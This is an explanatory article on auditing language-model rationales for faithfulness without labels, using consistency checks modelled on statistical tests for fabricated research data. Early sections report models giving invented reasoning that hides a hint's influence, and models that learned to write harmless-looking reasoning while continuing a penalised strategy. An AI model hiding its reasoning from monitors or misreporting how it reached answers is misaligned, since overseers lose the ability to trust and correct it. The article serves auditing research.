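# Detecting fabricated model rationales with consistency checks that need no ground truth

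## What a fabricated rationale is and what an auditor without labels can see

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can give reasons for its answers. Those reasons are the answer's rationale, whether the model writes them before or after the answer. A rationale written step by step before the final answer is a chain of thought. Many researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. But a model can write a fluent rationale that has little to do with what produced the answer, and an auditor may have to find such rationales without knowing the right answers.

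In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a multiple-choice algebra problem. It answered E, which was wrong. When they added a hint pointing to the right answer, B, the model wrote a smooth derivation of B in its chain of thought and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only this derivation could not tell it from real problem-solving.

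We can only infer from the pair that the model settled on B first and wrote the algebra afterwards. The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and on 59% of the problems where Llama switched in this way, one more attempt without the hint also reached the right answer. So the model may have been able to find B without the hint. Angdembay and colleagues claim only that the answer differed when the hint was present and that the text didn't mention the hint.

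### Correct, plausible, faithful

A rationale is correct if its steps and answer are right by the standards of the subject, such as algebra or medicine. It is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating plausibility with faithfulness and asked them to evaluate each separately.

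A right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 14, adds the three sides and answers 31. The rationale is wrong, but it is faithful if that error led to 31. Suppose instead that the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, and then the rationale is both wrong and unfaithful.

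A correct rationale can also be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a medical model that gets the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use that explanation to check the diagnosis, which is a fair argument for tolerating it, but the explanation can also hide a systematic error until the copying goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, citing a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

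A rationale can also be faithful but unconvincing. A model that writes "I chose B because you suggested it" has reported its reason accurately. Angdembay and colleagues excluded three traces from their hint experiment because the model had openly deferred in this way.

A wrong answer or an unconvincing text is therefore not a reliable sign of unfaithfulness. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,183 chains of thought, of which 185 were unfaithful but reached the right answer and 189 were faithful but reached a wrong one.

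### Fabrication without intent

A fabricated rationale is an unfaithful one that presents invented reasons as the real ones. The term describes the text and implies no intent to deceive. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Researchers traced its internal computation and found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

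That case can be explained without a motive. The network computes along many paths at once, while a written explanation has to give one step at a time. People, too, often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their choices without being aware of the real ones, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977. Barez and colleagues cite this work but caution against concluding that models think like humans. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that tuning models on human ratings could also make their explanations less faithful. An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, proposes that sentences in a chain of thought mostly serve to reach the answer, and that mentioning an influence may bring no benefit.

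A model may still be concealing its reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers penalised models for suspicious-looking reasoning, and the models learned to write harmless text while continuing the harmful strategy. But an auditor can establish that a rationale is false without determining why.

Omission is harder to classify. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any verbal explanation compresses the underlying computation. Many of the chains that a hint test had flagged counted as faithful on other measures, more than half of them in some models. The objection seems right about omission but much weaker when a rationale describes a procedure the model did not use. The derivation of B certainly omits the hint, but it is unclear whether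 the model invented the procedure it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because no explanation fully captures a model's reasoning.

### What each level of access allows

The auditor here is an outsider, such as a medical regulator examining a diagnostic model or a financial regulator examining a model that gives reasons for refusing loans. How much an outsider may see depends largely on the developer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven pre-agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

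An auditor who has only stored outputs, such as a year of loan refusals, can read them and count what they contain but cannot question the model. Reading catches some failures. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses 13, so the written steps cannot be how it reached the answer. The derivation of B, however, would pass such a reading. What an auditor can find also depends on which text the developer kept. Young (2026), in *LIE TO ME*, tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before a separate final reply. By a keyword count, the reasoning acknowledged an influential hint in about 87.5% of cases and the reply in about 28.6%, so an archive of replies alone would have lost most of the acknowledgments.

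Fresh queries let the auditor change the question and see how the model responds, which is how the switch from E to B was discovered. This is black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit, while Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is not enough. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), providers also sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model without notice when their servers are overloaded. Two contradictory answers may then come from different models, and the auditor would wrongly blame the rationale.

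Answer probabilities, which a model assigns to the possible answers, let an auditor track the model's confidence step by step. If the model already gives answer B a 95% probability before the first line of algebra, the algebra probably contributed little to the answer. Developers of closed models often withhold these probabilities. For example, Shen and colleagues had to leave the probability-based tests blank for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

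Internal activations are the values that pass between a network's layers as it computes. Barez and colleagues consider them the only way to detect shortcuts like the lookup table in the addition example, where the text can be perfectly coherent. Few outsiders can see them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reserves full activations for the top tier of its proposed scheme, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers mostly work by querying models. Access to more activations does not always help much. When Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies in the replies of four language models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, but access to further layers mattered far less. This result may not apply to fabricated rationales, which are different from lies. The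 small networks also needed between 100 and 3,000 examples per model already labelled as honest or lying.

### Two kinds of missing label

A domain label is the known correct answer to a question. The financial regulator does not have one for an applicant the model refused, because nobody will learn whether that person would have repaid. A faithfulness label is a judgement of whether a given rationale is faithful. The auditor may lack both labels, and having one does not supply the other.

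Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, which helps an auditor who has no domain labels. Young demonstrates the separation with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in which about 6.7% of the answer key is wrong. Those errors distort measurements of a model's accuracy but not of its faithfulness, because a model that changes its answer after a hint and invents another justification is unfaithful whichever answer the key marks as correct. Jacovi and Goldberg went further and advised keeping correct answers out of faithfulness tests altogether, because they bias the evaluator towards what the model should have done.

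Faithfulness labels are harder to get. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that every test relies on a proxy because nobody can directly observe the process these labels describe. Shen and colleagues used two expert annotators, who judged each chain separately, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, between 0.81 and 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the two annotators read the text the same way, but Jacovi and Goldberg deny that people can judge faithfulness by reading at all.

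One of the published examples lends their doubt some support. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model traced the word to a Greek term for deep sleep and concluded that it had never stood for anything. The inference is sensible and the answer is right, but the annotators marked the reasoning unfaithful for "Overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". The labels also changed in a later release of the collection, analysed by Angdembay and colleagues, which had 107 correct but unfaithful chains instead of 185.

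An auditor can instead construct the label by experiment, as with the hint about B. A case built so that its faithfulness is known in advance is called a planted control. The repeat attempts on Llama's problems show that a label constructed this way can still be uncertain.

### Counting a test's errors

Suppose a test flags every rationale whose answer is wrong. An auditor without domain labels could not run it, but it is a simple illustration, and Angdembay and colleagues report the counts for it. This example treats rationales that the annotators labeled "unfaithful" as fabricated.

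| | Judged unfaithful | Judged faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (answer wrong) | 233 | 281 | 514 |
| Passed (answer right) | 107 | 682 | 789 |
| Total | 340 | 963 | 1,303 |

Sensitivity is the share of fabricated items that the test flags, here 69% (233 of 340). The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags, here 29% (281 of 963). The base rate is the share of all examined items that are fabricated, here 26% (340 of 1,303).

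The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate of fabrication. In the table, 233 of the 514 flags are correct, a little under half. If the same test were applied to 1,000 rationales of which only 50 were fabricated, it would flag about 34 of those and about 277 genuine ones, so roughly one flag in nine would be correct.

Many tests give a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers usually summarise them by the AUROC. This is the chance that the test scores a random fabricated item above a random genuine one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower is worse. The flag in the table has an AUROC of about 0.70. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a test can have a respectable AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms.

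Researchers use faithfulness labels to fill in a table like this and score their detectors. An auditor without labels sees only the right-hand column, 514 flags and 789 passes, and cannot tell how many rationales in each group are fabricated.

### Two families of test

An auditor without labels can still compare a model's outputs with one another. A consistency check tests whether several outputs can all be true together, or whether they fit the model's description of itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the things they compare. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again with the rivers swapped, the auditor can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing either river's length. A single contradiction could be a simple mistake, but a consistent bias towards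 yes, with different reasons each time, suggests that the reasons don't determine the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that all existing tests of faithfulness measure whether outputs agree, and not faithfulness itself.

A distributional test checks whether a batch of outputs has the statistical spread and associations that genuine outputs would have. Suppose a model writes 5,000 loan refusals and cites heavy debt as often for applicants with small debts as for those with large ones. The batch looks wrong, even though any one letter might read well. To know what variation is normal, the auditor usually needs a reference sample of comparable material believed to be genuine, and it is not obvious where to find one for model rationales.

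Investigators of research fraud have faced the same task for decades. A journal editor with a suspicious table of trial results does not have the patients' true measurements and did not watch the author produce the numbers, but can check whether the figures are compatible with each other and whether they vary as real measurements do. Investigators have caught people with these methods and wrongly accused others, so there is a record of how the methods perform on real cases.

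## How statistical tests for fabricated research data work

An investigator who doubts a published study often has only the article. It gives the number of participants, the mean of their scores and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. Some tests show that no set of scores could have produced a reported figure. Others show that honest sampling would very rarely produce the reported figures. An impossible figure proves that the article contains an error, though it may only be a typo. The case against an improbable figure depends on the investigator's assumptions about how chance works in that study.

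### Figures that cannot be right

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the simplest check, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), for whole-number data such as questionnaire answers. Suppose 28 people rate their mood from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. A total of 98 gives a mean of 3.50 and a total of 99 gives 3.54, so a reported mean of 3.51 is impossible.

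GRIM needs only the mean and the group size, but it can't show which of them is wrong. The group size may be wrong, for example, because some participants skipped the question. In *Tools of the data detective*, a review of these methods, Crone and Green (2025) consider carelessness a more likely cause of an impossible mean than fabrication, which they consider rare. They also note that GRIM stops working in groups of more than about 100. Possible means are then less than 0.01 apart, so every mean with two decimals is possible.

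Jordan Anaya's GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations (SDs). Suppose ten people give whole-number scores with a mean of 3.50, so the scores add up to 35. The SD then depends only on the sum of the squared scores. This sum must be odd, because 35 is odd and squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even. A sum of 151 gives an SD of 1.78 and a sum of 153 gives 1.84. An SD of 1.81 would need a sum of 152, so it is impossible.

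A third program, SPRITE, builds sets of scores that match a reported mean and SD, so that an investigator can see what the data might have looked like. Its developers applied it to a Cornell Food and Brand Lab study of how many carrots children aged three to five ate. According to the reconstruction, some children must have eaten at least 46, which is arithmetically possible but defies common sense. Crone and Green warn that SPRITE finds only some of the data sets that fit, so it needs support from other checks. Journals retracted 15 of the lab's studies after investigators used GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE on its work.

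The program statcheck looks for contradictions in reported significance tests. These tests produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were involved. Psychologists normally report the p-value with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom (which reflect the sample size), and these two numbers determine the p-value. For example, t(59) = 3.55 gives a p-value below 0.001, so an article that prints p = 0.03 beside it contains a mistake. The program assumes the standard reporting format and a two-sided test, since a one-sided test can halve the p-value. It is fast enough to check whole literatures. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020), for example, presents a collection of 688,112 results extracted from psychology articles.

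### Groups that are too alike

A careful fabricator can make the arithmetic work, but inventing the right amount of random variation is harder. If a researcher randomly divides 200 people into two groups, the groups will differ slightly in age, weight and other traits. Hartgerink simulated ten such studies, with 100 people per group and a standard deviation of about 10. He also made up ten studies in which the groups were almost identical. Five of each are shown here.

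| Study | Genuine sampling: two group means | p-value | Fabricated: two group means | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.432 and 49.158 | 0.594 | 49.913 and 49.918 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 51.546 and 51.336 | 0.877 | 49.266 and 49.264 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 49.121 and 47.756 | 0.318 | 49.927 and 49.919 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 49.992 and 51.651 | 0.249 | 49.396 and 49.398 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 49.323 and 49.879 | 0.695 | 50.739 and 50.748 | 0.994 |

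With groups of this size, chance typically separates the means by about 1.4 (10 × √(2/100)), but the fabricated means are never more than about 0.01 apart. One match this close could be luck, but ten would be extremely unlikely. When only chance separates the groups, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in a hundred should exceed 0.99, yet all ten of the fabricated ones do.

Hartgerink measures this excess with a reversed version of Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values:

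χ² = −2 Σ ln(1 − (p − t)/(1 − t))

Here t is a cut-off, and the sum runs over the p-values above it. Hartgerink set t at 0.05 to keep only the results that were not statistically significant. The p-value of 0.594 in the first genuine study then adds 1.7 to the total, while the 0.997 beside it adds 11.5. Ten genuine results should total about 20. The simulated genuine studies total 18.4, and the fabricated ones total 118.0, which would almost never happen by chance. A researcher who runs a one-sided test in the wrong direction can also get many high p-values, so an investigator has to rule that out first.

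Variance analysis applies the same reasoning to standard deviations (SDs), which also vary from group to group. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) used it on work by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna. Sanna and colleagues had reported that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, 15 participants stood on a theatre stage, 15 in the orchestra pit and 15 at ground level, and each poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. The mean amounts were far apart, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the SDs were nearly identical, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

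Simonsohn first measured how much these three SDs varied by taking their standard deviation, 0.54. In a group of 15, an SD of about 25 typically differs from its true value by 25.11/√30, or 4.58, so the reported SDs were much closer together than expected. He then simulated the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing three random groups of 15 from populations with identical SDs. Only 1.3% of the simulations had SDs as similar as Sanna's. Hartgerink reports 1.21%, but attributes the figures to Dirk Smeesters, the psychologist in Simonsohn's other case.

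Assuming identical true SDs favours the suspect, because real differences between the populations would push the reported SDs further apart. Even so, a coincidence of about 1 in 80 is weak evidence when so many experiments are published, and Simonsohn did not rely on it. When he combined the paper's three experiments, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had SDs this similar. Other researchers using similar tasks had reported much more varied SDs, while another paper by Sanna showed the same uniformity. Simonsohn then obtained the raw data and reran the simulation by drawing from the actual scores, in case their distribution was unusual, and got nearly the same result. Sanna left his university, and five of his papers were retracted.

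In the Smeesters case, the means were too similar. Smeesters and a colleague had given 169 people a red, blue or white folder with a short writing task about, for example, Albert Einstein or Kate Moss, followed by 20 general knowledge questions. The theory predicted low scores in six of the twelve conditions and high scores in the other six. The six low means fell between 9.07 and 9.78, and the six high means between 11.43 and 12.07. With about 14 people per condition, chance alone should give the means within each set an SD of about 0.75, but their SD was only about 0.24. Simonsohn found means this similar in 21 of 100,000 simulations.

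Smeesters told his university's investigators that he might have marked two questions wrongly. Simonsohn replied that marking errors add noise, but these data had too little. Akst reports in *Misconduct Shakeup* that the investigators concluded they had no confidence in the scientific integrity of the studies, and that Smeesters resigned.

### Carlisle's method and the Fujii retractions

The largest fabrication case began in April 2000, when Peter Kranke and two colleagues wrote in a letter to a journal that the results of the Japanese anaesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii were "incredibly nice". They meant this as an accusation, but nobody heeded it, according to Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught*. Twelve years later, the British anaesthesiologist John Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials.

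Carlisle looked at the baseline variables, such as age and weight, which researchers measure before treatment starts. In a properly randomised trial, only chance can make the groups differ on these. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe the current version of his method, which has four steps:

1. Collect the mean, SD and group size for every baseline variable in the trial.
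2. Calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups on each variable. Do this by simulation, by analysis of variance and, if there are only two groups, by a t-test.
3. Subtract each p-value from 1. For each variable, keep whichever result is closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious one.
4. Combine the results into a single p-value for the trial by Stouffer's method: convert each one to a z-score (its position on the standard bell curve), add the z-scores, divide by the square root of their number and convert back.

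Suppose a trial reports five baseline variables, each with an ordinary p-value of 0.95. Subtracting each p-value from 1 gives 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score of −1.64. The five z-scores add up to −8.2, and dividing by √5 gives −3.7. The combined p-value is about 0.0001, so groups this similar would turn up in about one trial in 10,000. Because of the subtraction, a combined p-value near 0 means the groups are too alike, the reverse of Hartgerink's table. A value near 1 means they are too different, which can happen when randomisation fails.

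This calculation assumes that the baseline variables are independent, which they rarely are. Taller people tend to be heavier, so two groups that match on height will probably match on weight too, and the second match adds little evidence. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* (Proschan and Shaw, 2020) calculates how much this dependence matters for one of Fujii's studies, in which 24 dogs received one of three doses of a sedative. Three of the blood pressure measures had identical means in all three groups (5, 12 and 8, respectively).

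Proschan and Shaw compared two of the groups on eight variables, converted each difference to a z-score and added up the squares. The total should have been around 8 but was 0.26. If the variables were independent, chance would produce a total that small about once in 100,000 studies. It would do so about once in 180 if every pair had a correlation of 0.9, and once in seven, which is unremarkable, if all eight were perfectly correlated. Proschan and Shaw thought even 0.9 was unrealistically high for a real experiment, so they considered the evidence strong enough to justify an investigation. But a baseline table doesn't report the correlations, so it can hardly prove fraud on its own.

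The formula Carlisle used in 2012 was also wrong, as simulations later showed. He and his co-authors corrected it in *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables* (2015), but even the corrected formula was inaccurate for trials that reported heavily rounded means, so they recommended simulation instead. The recalculation reduced the number of Fujii's trials with a p-value below 0.00001 from 24 to 12. The conclusion about Fujii did not change, because 102 of his 158 trials still had a p-value below 0.05, and chance would produce about eight.

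Carlisle's analysis raised the suspicion of fabrication, and a committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists established it by examining laboratory notebooks and hospital records and interviewing Fujii and his co-authors. The committee concluded that he had never seen the patients he described or given them the drugs, according to Akst's *Anesthesiologist Fabricates 172 Papers*. Many accounts put his retractions at 183, but Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023) corrected this to 172. The higher figure came from a list of papers that investigators wanted retracted, and journals did not act on all of them.

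### First and last digits

With the raw data, or any long list of numbers, an investigator can also count digits. In many natural collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, far more begin with 1 than with 9. According to Benford's law, the share that begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. Steady growth helps explain the pattern. A town's population has to double to go from 10,000 to 20,000, but it needs to grow by only a ninth to go from 90,000 to 100,000. Towns therefore spend more time at populations that begin with 1. Someone who invents 1,000 populations and uses each first digit equally often will have about 111 that begin with 9, while the law predicts 46.

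Benford's law fits only some kinds of data. The numbers must have a true zero and cover a very wide range, from 1 to 1,000,000 according to Hartgerink or 1 to 100,000 according to Crone and Green. Genuine adult heights in centimetres, for example, don't fit because nearly all begin with 1. The law also doesn't apply if high or low values were cut off or people favoured round numbers. Auditors use it on financial accounts, but both reviews conclude that psychological data rarely qualify. Hartgerink also cites experiments in which people invented numbers that followed the law. Crone and Green object that those participants were making up meaningless numbers, and cite another experiment in which the law did expose invented statistical results.

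The final digit of a precise measurement is close to random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. Suppose someone invents 200 weights to the nearest 0.1 kg and mostly avoids ending them in 0 or 5 because those digits look too round. The digits 0 and 5 each appear 4 times, and the other eight each appear 24 times. A chi-squared test takes the difference between each count and the expected 20, squares it, divides it by 20 and adds up the results, for a total of 32. If the final digits were random, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such lists would have a total that large.

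This works only if the measurements are precise enough. When Hartgerink drew 100,000 values from a bell curve, the first and second digits were clearly unevenly distributed, and only from the third digit on were they nearly uniform. The people who supply the data must also not round their numbers. Another of Smeesters' studies asked participants how much they would pay for two T-shirts. People like to name round prices, and in every comparable study Simonsohn collected, more than 20% of the answers were multiples of five, often far more. In Smeesters' data the share was about 20%, as expected if someone had picked the numbers at random. Uniform last digits were therefore a warning sign here, although they would be reassuring in a table of laboratory weights.

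### Effects that are too large and associations that are missing

Fabricators usually want to show that something works, and they may make the effect too large. Researchers compare results across studies by converting them to an effect size, such as d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, or the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. For example, t(59) = 3.55 corresponds to a d of 0.92 or an r of 0.42. In the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who confessed to inventing data, investigators found effects that explained up to 95% of the variation in people's responses. Some were larger than such imprecise measurements should have allowed.

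Most suspicious effects are less extreme than that, so an investigator needs to compare them with similar studies. Crone and Green imagine a drug trial that reports a d of 0.95 when six earlier trials of similar treatments found 0.65, 0.25, 0.32, 0.76, 0.32 and 0.21. They suggest a Wilcoxon test, a standard rank-based test, which finds a significant difference between 0.95 and the earlier results. But this shows only that the typical trial does not find an effect of 0.95. A single trial, especially a small one, can land well above the average by luck. The 0.95 result is about 2.3 SDs above the mean of the six, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to accuse anyone of fabrication.

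If there are no similar studies, a researcher can run a maximal positive control, an experiment designed to produce the largest plausible effect. A published effect larger than the one this experiment produces is suspect. Crone and Green consider the approach promising but little used.

A fabricator may also make each variable look realistic but forget how the variables should relate. Someone who would pay a lot for one T-shirt will usually pay a lot for a nearly identical one. When Simonsohn asked people what they would pay for the two shirts from Smeesters' study, their answers had a correlation of 0.80. In Smeesters' data, the correlation was −0.67. The blog Data Colada describes a similar failure in a study of how people judge the size of coins. Participants' ratings of shame and embarrassment had a correlation of −0.27, and their ratings of fear and anxiety had almost none, although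 in real people the emotions in each pair are positively correlated.

The T-shirts are an easy case because anyone can guess what the correlation should look like. Hartgerink describes a more general procedure. In tests of reaction time, people who are slower on average also tend to be more variable. An investigator collects this correlation from many trustworthy studies and checks where the suspect study's correlation falls among them. In Hartgerink's invented example, the genuine correlations average 0.12 with an SD of 0.1. A reported correlation of 0.2 would be unremarkable, but 0.5 would exceed more than 99.9% of the genuine ones.

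### The common premise and the need for comparison

Nearly all the improbability tests are based on the idea that people are bad at imitating chance. When asked to imagine four coin tosses, almost nobody imagines four heads or four tails, although real coins produce one or the other 12.5% of the time. Simonsohn predicted that someone inventing test scores would likewise avoid repeating the same score too often. He tested this on Smeesters' general knowledge data by counting how often the most common score appeared in each of the twelve conditions. The counts added up to 33, and only 21 of 100,000 simulations had a total that low. In the simulations, this total was only weakly correlated with the similarity of the means, so the two results were largely separate evidence.

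The premise is about people who make up numbers in their heads. If a fabricator instead has a computer draw the numbers from a suitable random distribution, the means and SDs will vary naturally and the similarity tests will find nothing. The effect sizes and correlations could still be wrong, because getting them right requires knowing what real data on the subject look like.

The tests also differ in whether they need a reference sample of comparable studies. GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck don't, because arithmetic determines which figures are possible. Variance analysis, Carlisle's method and the digit tests can compare the data with what probability theory predicts, as long as the theory's assumptions hold for those data. Comparable studies are the best way to check those assumptions, which is why Simonsohn collected other researchers' SDs and prices. Effect-size and association tests nearly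 always need a reference sample, since no theory predicts how strongly a drug should work or how closely two emotions should be linked. Crone and Green note that such a sample may not exist for a new topic or a new kind of measurement.

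## How often the tests for fabricated data are wrong

The tests' reputation comes from cases such as Fujii's and Smeesters', where investigators already had a suspect. Those cases show that a test can catch a fabricator, but not how many fabricators it misses or how many honest researchers it would flag. To measure those error rates, researchers need data sets known to be genuine or fabricated.

### Fabrication on request

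*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) describes two experiments in which Hartgerink and three colleagues paid psychologists to fabricate data. The participants knew that the team would try to detect the fabrication with statistics, but not how. In each experiment, the three participants whose data were hardest to detect won a bonus.

The first experiment used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. In the Many Labs project, 36 laboratories had each run the same four anchoring experiments, providing 36 genuine data sets. Then 39 psychologists invented results for the same four experiments. They had to make up means and SDs for men and women who had seen a high or a low number, with a clear effect of the number and no effect of sex. A spreadsheet recalculated the significance tests as they typed, so they could adjust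 the figures until the results met these requirements.

In this table, a test flags a data set if its p-value is below 0.01.

| Test | AUROC | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many high p-values (men against women) | 0.501 | 12 | 6 |
| Too many high p-values (interaction of sex and anchor) | 0.516 | 11 | 8 |
| SDs too similar, equal true spread assumed | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
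| The same, using the range of the SDs | 0.544 | 39 | 36 |
| SDs too similar, each condition with its own spread (range) | 0.827 | 9 | 0 |
| Planned combination of p-value and variance tests | 0.580 | 19 | 16 |

The search for too many high p-values did no better than guessing, although it had helped to expose Stapel. Hartgerink and colleagues suggest this is because participants in this study could watch the p-values on their screens, whereas investigators in the Stapel case compared means from different papers, which a fabricator never sees side by side.

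The variance tests failed because the team's preregistered analysis plan (one published in advance) assumed that all 16 SDs in a data set came from populations with the same spread. This was unrealistic, because the experiments asked about things as different as distances in miles and numbers of babies born. The AUROC was 0.264, which means that a genuine set looked more suspicious than a fabricated one about 74% of the time. The assumption of equal spreads had favoured the suspect in the Sanna case, but here it led one version of the test to flag no sets and another, which used the gap between the most extreme SDs, to flag all 75.

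After the team corrected the test to let the spread differ between conditions, it caught 9 of the 39 fabricated sets and flagged none of the 36 genuine ones. This is the best result in the table, but the team made the correction after seeing the data. Finding no false positives in only 36 sets is also consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 8%.

The size of the anchoring effect was about as informative as the corrected variance test and much simpler to check. The median correlation was 0.89 for the invented effects and 0.66 for the genuine ones. In each of the four experiments, more than half of the invented effects were larger than all 36 genuine effects.

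The second experiment used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word appears in. They are slower when the two don't match, for example when the word "red" appears in green. The team recruited 28 psychologists, mostly through Dutch universities. For each of 25 imaginary people, every psychologist invented an average response time and a standard deviation for matching colours and another pair for mismatched colours. They later explained their method in an interview. The 21 genuine data sets came from a later round of Many Labs.

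Both digit tests failed. Benford's law flagged the average response times in all 49 sets, and the invented averages fitted the law better than the genuine ones, with AUROCs below 0.04. The team had expected this, because response times cover too narrow a range for the law, but they were surprised that the last-digit test failed too. Its AUROCs lay between 0.38 and 0.51, and it never flagged more than two of the fabricated sets. The test relies on people being bad at imitating random last digits, and these psychologists could do it well enough.

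Other tests did far better. The correlation between a person's average time and SD gave AUROCs of about 0.82 and 0.83. Testing the size of the Stroop effect gave 0.98, and only 3 of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. The variance test separated genuine from invented data perfectly, though the team doubts it would do so in another sample. The planned combination of ten tests gave 0.959.

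Yet the highest p-value that this combination gave for any of the 49 sets was 0.003, so the usual cut-off of 0.05 would have flagged all 21 genuine sets. The team could see the problem only because they had genuine sets for comparison, so they refused to recommend general cut-offs. An auditor without faithfulness labels has no such comparison. A test might rank a model's rationales well and still give the auditor no usable cut-off between faithful and fabricated ones.

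Both experiments were small and used famous effects, so the exact figures may not carry over to other kinds of data. More than half of their data sets were fabricated, far above the 2% of scientists who admit to misconduct in surveys. Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that if 2% of data sets were fabricated, a test that caught every fabrication and flagged only 5% of genuine sets would still be wrong about 71% of the sets it flagged.

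### Retracted papers and their neighbours

Data that volunteers invent for a gift card may differ from data that researchers invent to advance their careers. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, therefore used 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, and compared them with 366 papers with similar topics and designs from the same journals and years.

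| | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Means that pass GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Pairs of mean and SD that pass GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Significance tests with a minor error (statcheck) | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Significance tests with an error that changes the verdict (statcheck) | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Papers with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size (d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

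Each row covers fewer papers than the full sample because many articles lacked the numbers the tests need. Only 39 retracted and 64 comparison papers contained means that GRIM could test, and statcheck could read 34 retracted and 195 comparison papers. Papers also rarely gave the size of each group, so Crone estimated it by dividing the total sample evenly among the groups and rounding down. A wrong estimate can make a possible mean look impossible, or the reverse.

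Even so, the arithmetic checks look nearly useless for telling the retracted papers from the others. Impossible means were hardly more common in the retracted papers, and statcheck found fewer errors there. Crone suggests that fabricators may check their reporting more carefully to avoid suspicion, or may choose p-values to fit the result they want. A simpler explanation may be that someone who invents raw scores and analyses them with ordinary software will get means, SDs and p-values that agree with each other.

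Effect size was the only useful signal. Crone had enough data to compare 36 individual retracted papers with their neighbours, and 19 had significantly larger effects, which suggests a sensitivity of about one half. The comparison gives no false-positive rate, because Crone didn't test individual comparison papers against each other in the same way. The sensitivity estimate may also be too high, because someone had to become suspicious of these papers before they were retracted. If large effects aroused that suspicion, the sample would leave out fabricated papers with modest effects.

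The comparison papers had large effects too. In a collection of 147,328 correlations from published research, the median corresponded to a d of 0.32, compared with their 0.57. An investigator who took 0.32 as the norm would have found the comparison papers suspicious as well. Hartgerink and colleagues warn that because journals prefer striking results, published effects are often larger than the true ones, as fabricated effects are. They recommend taking reference samples from large replication projects such as Many Labs, where the laboratories report whatever they find.

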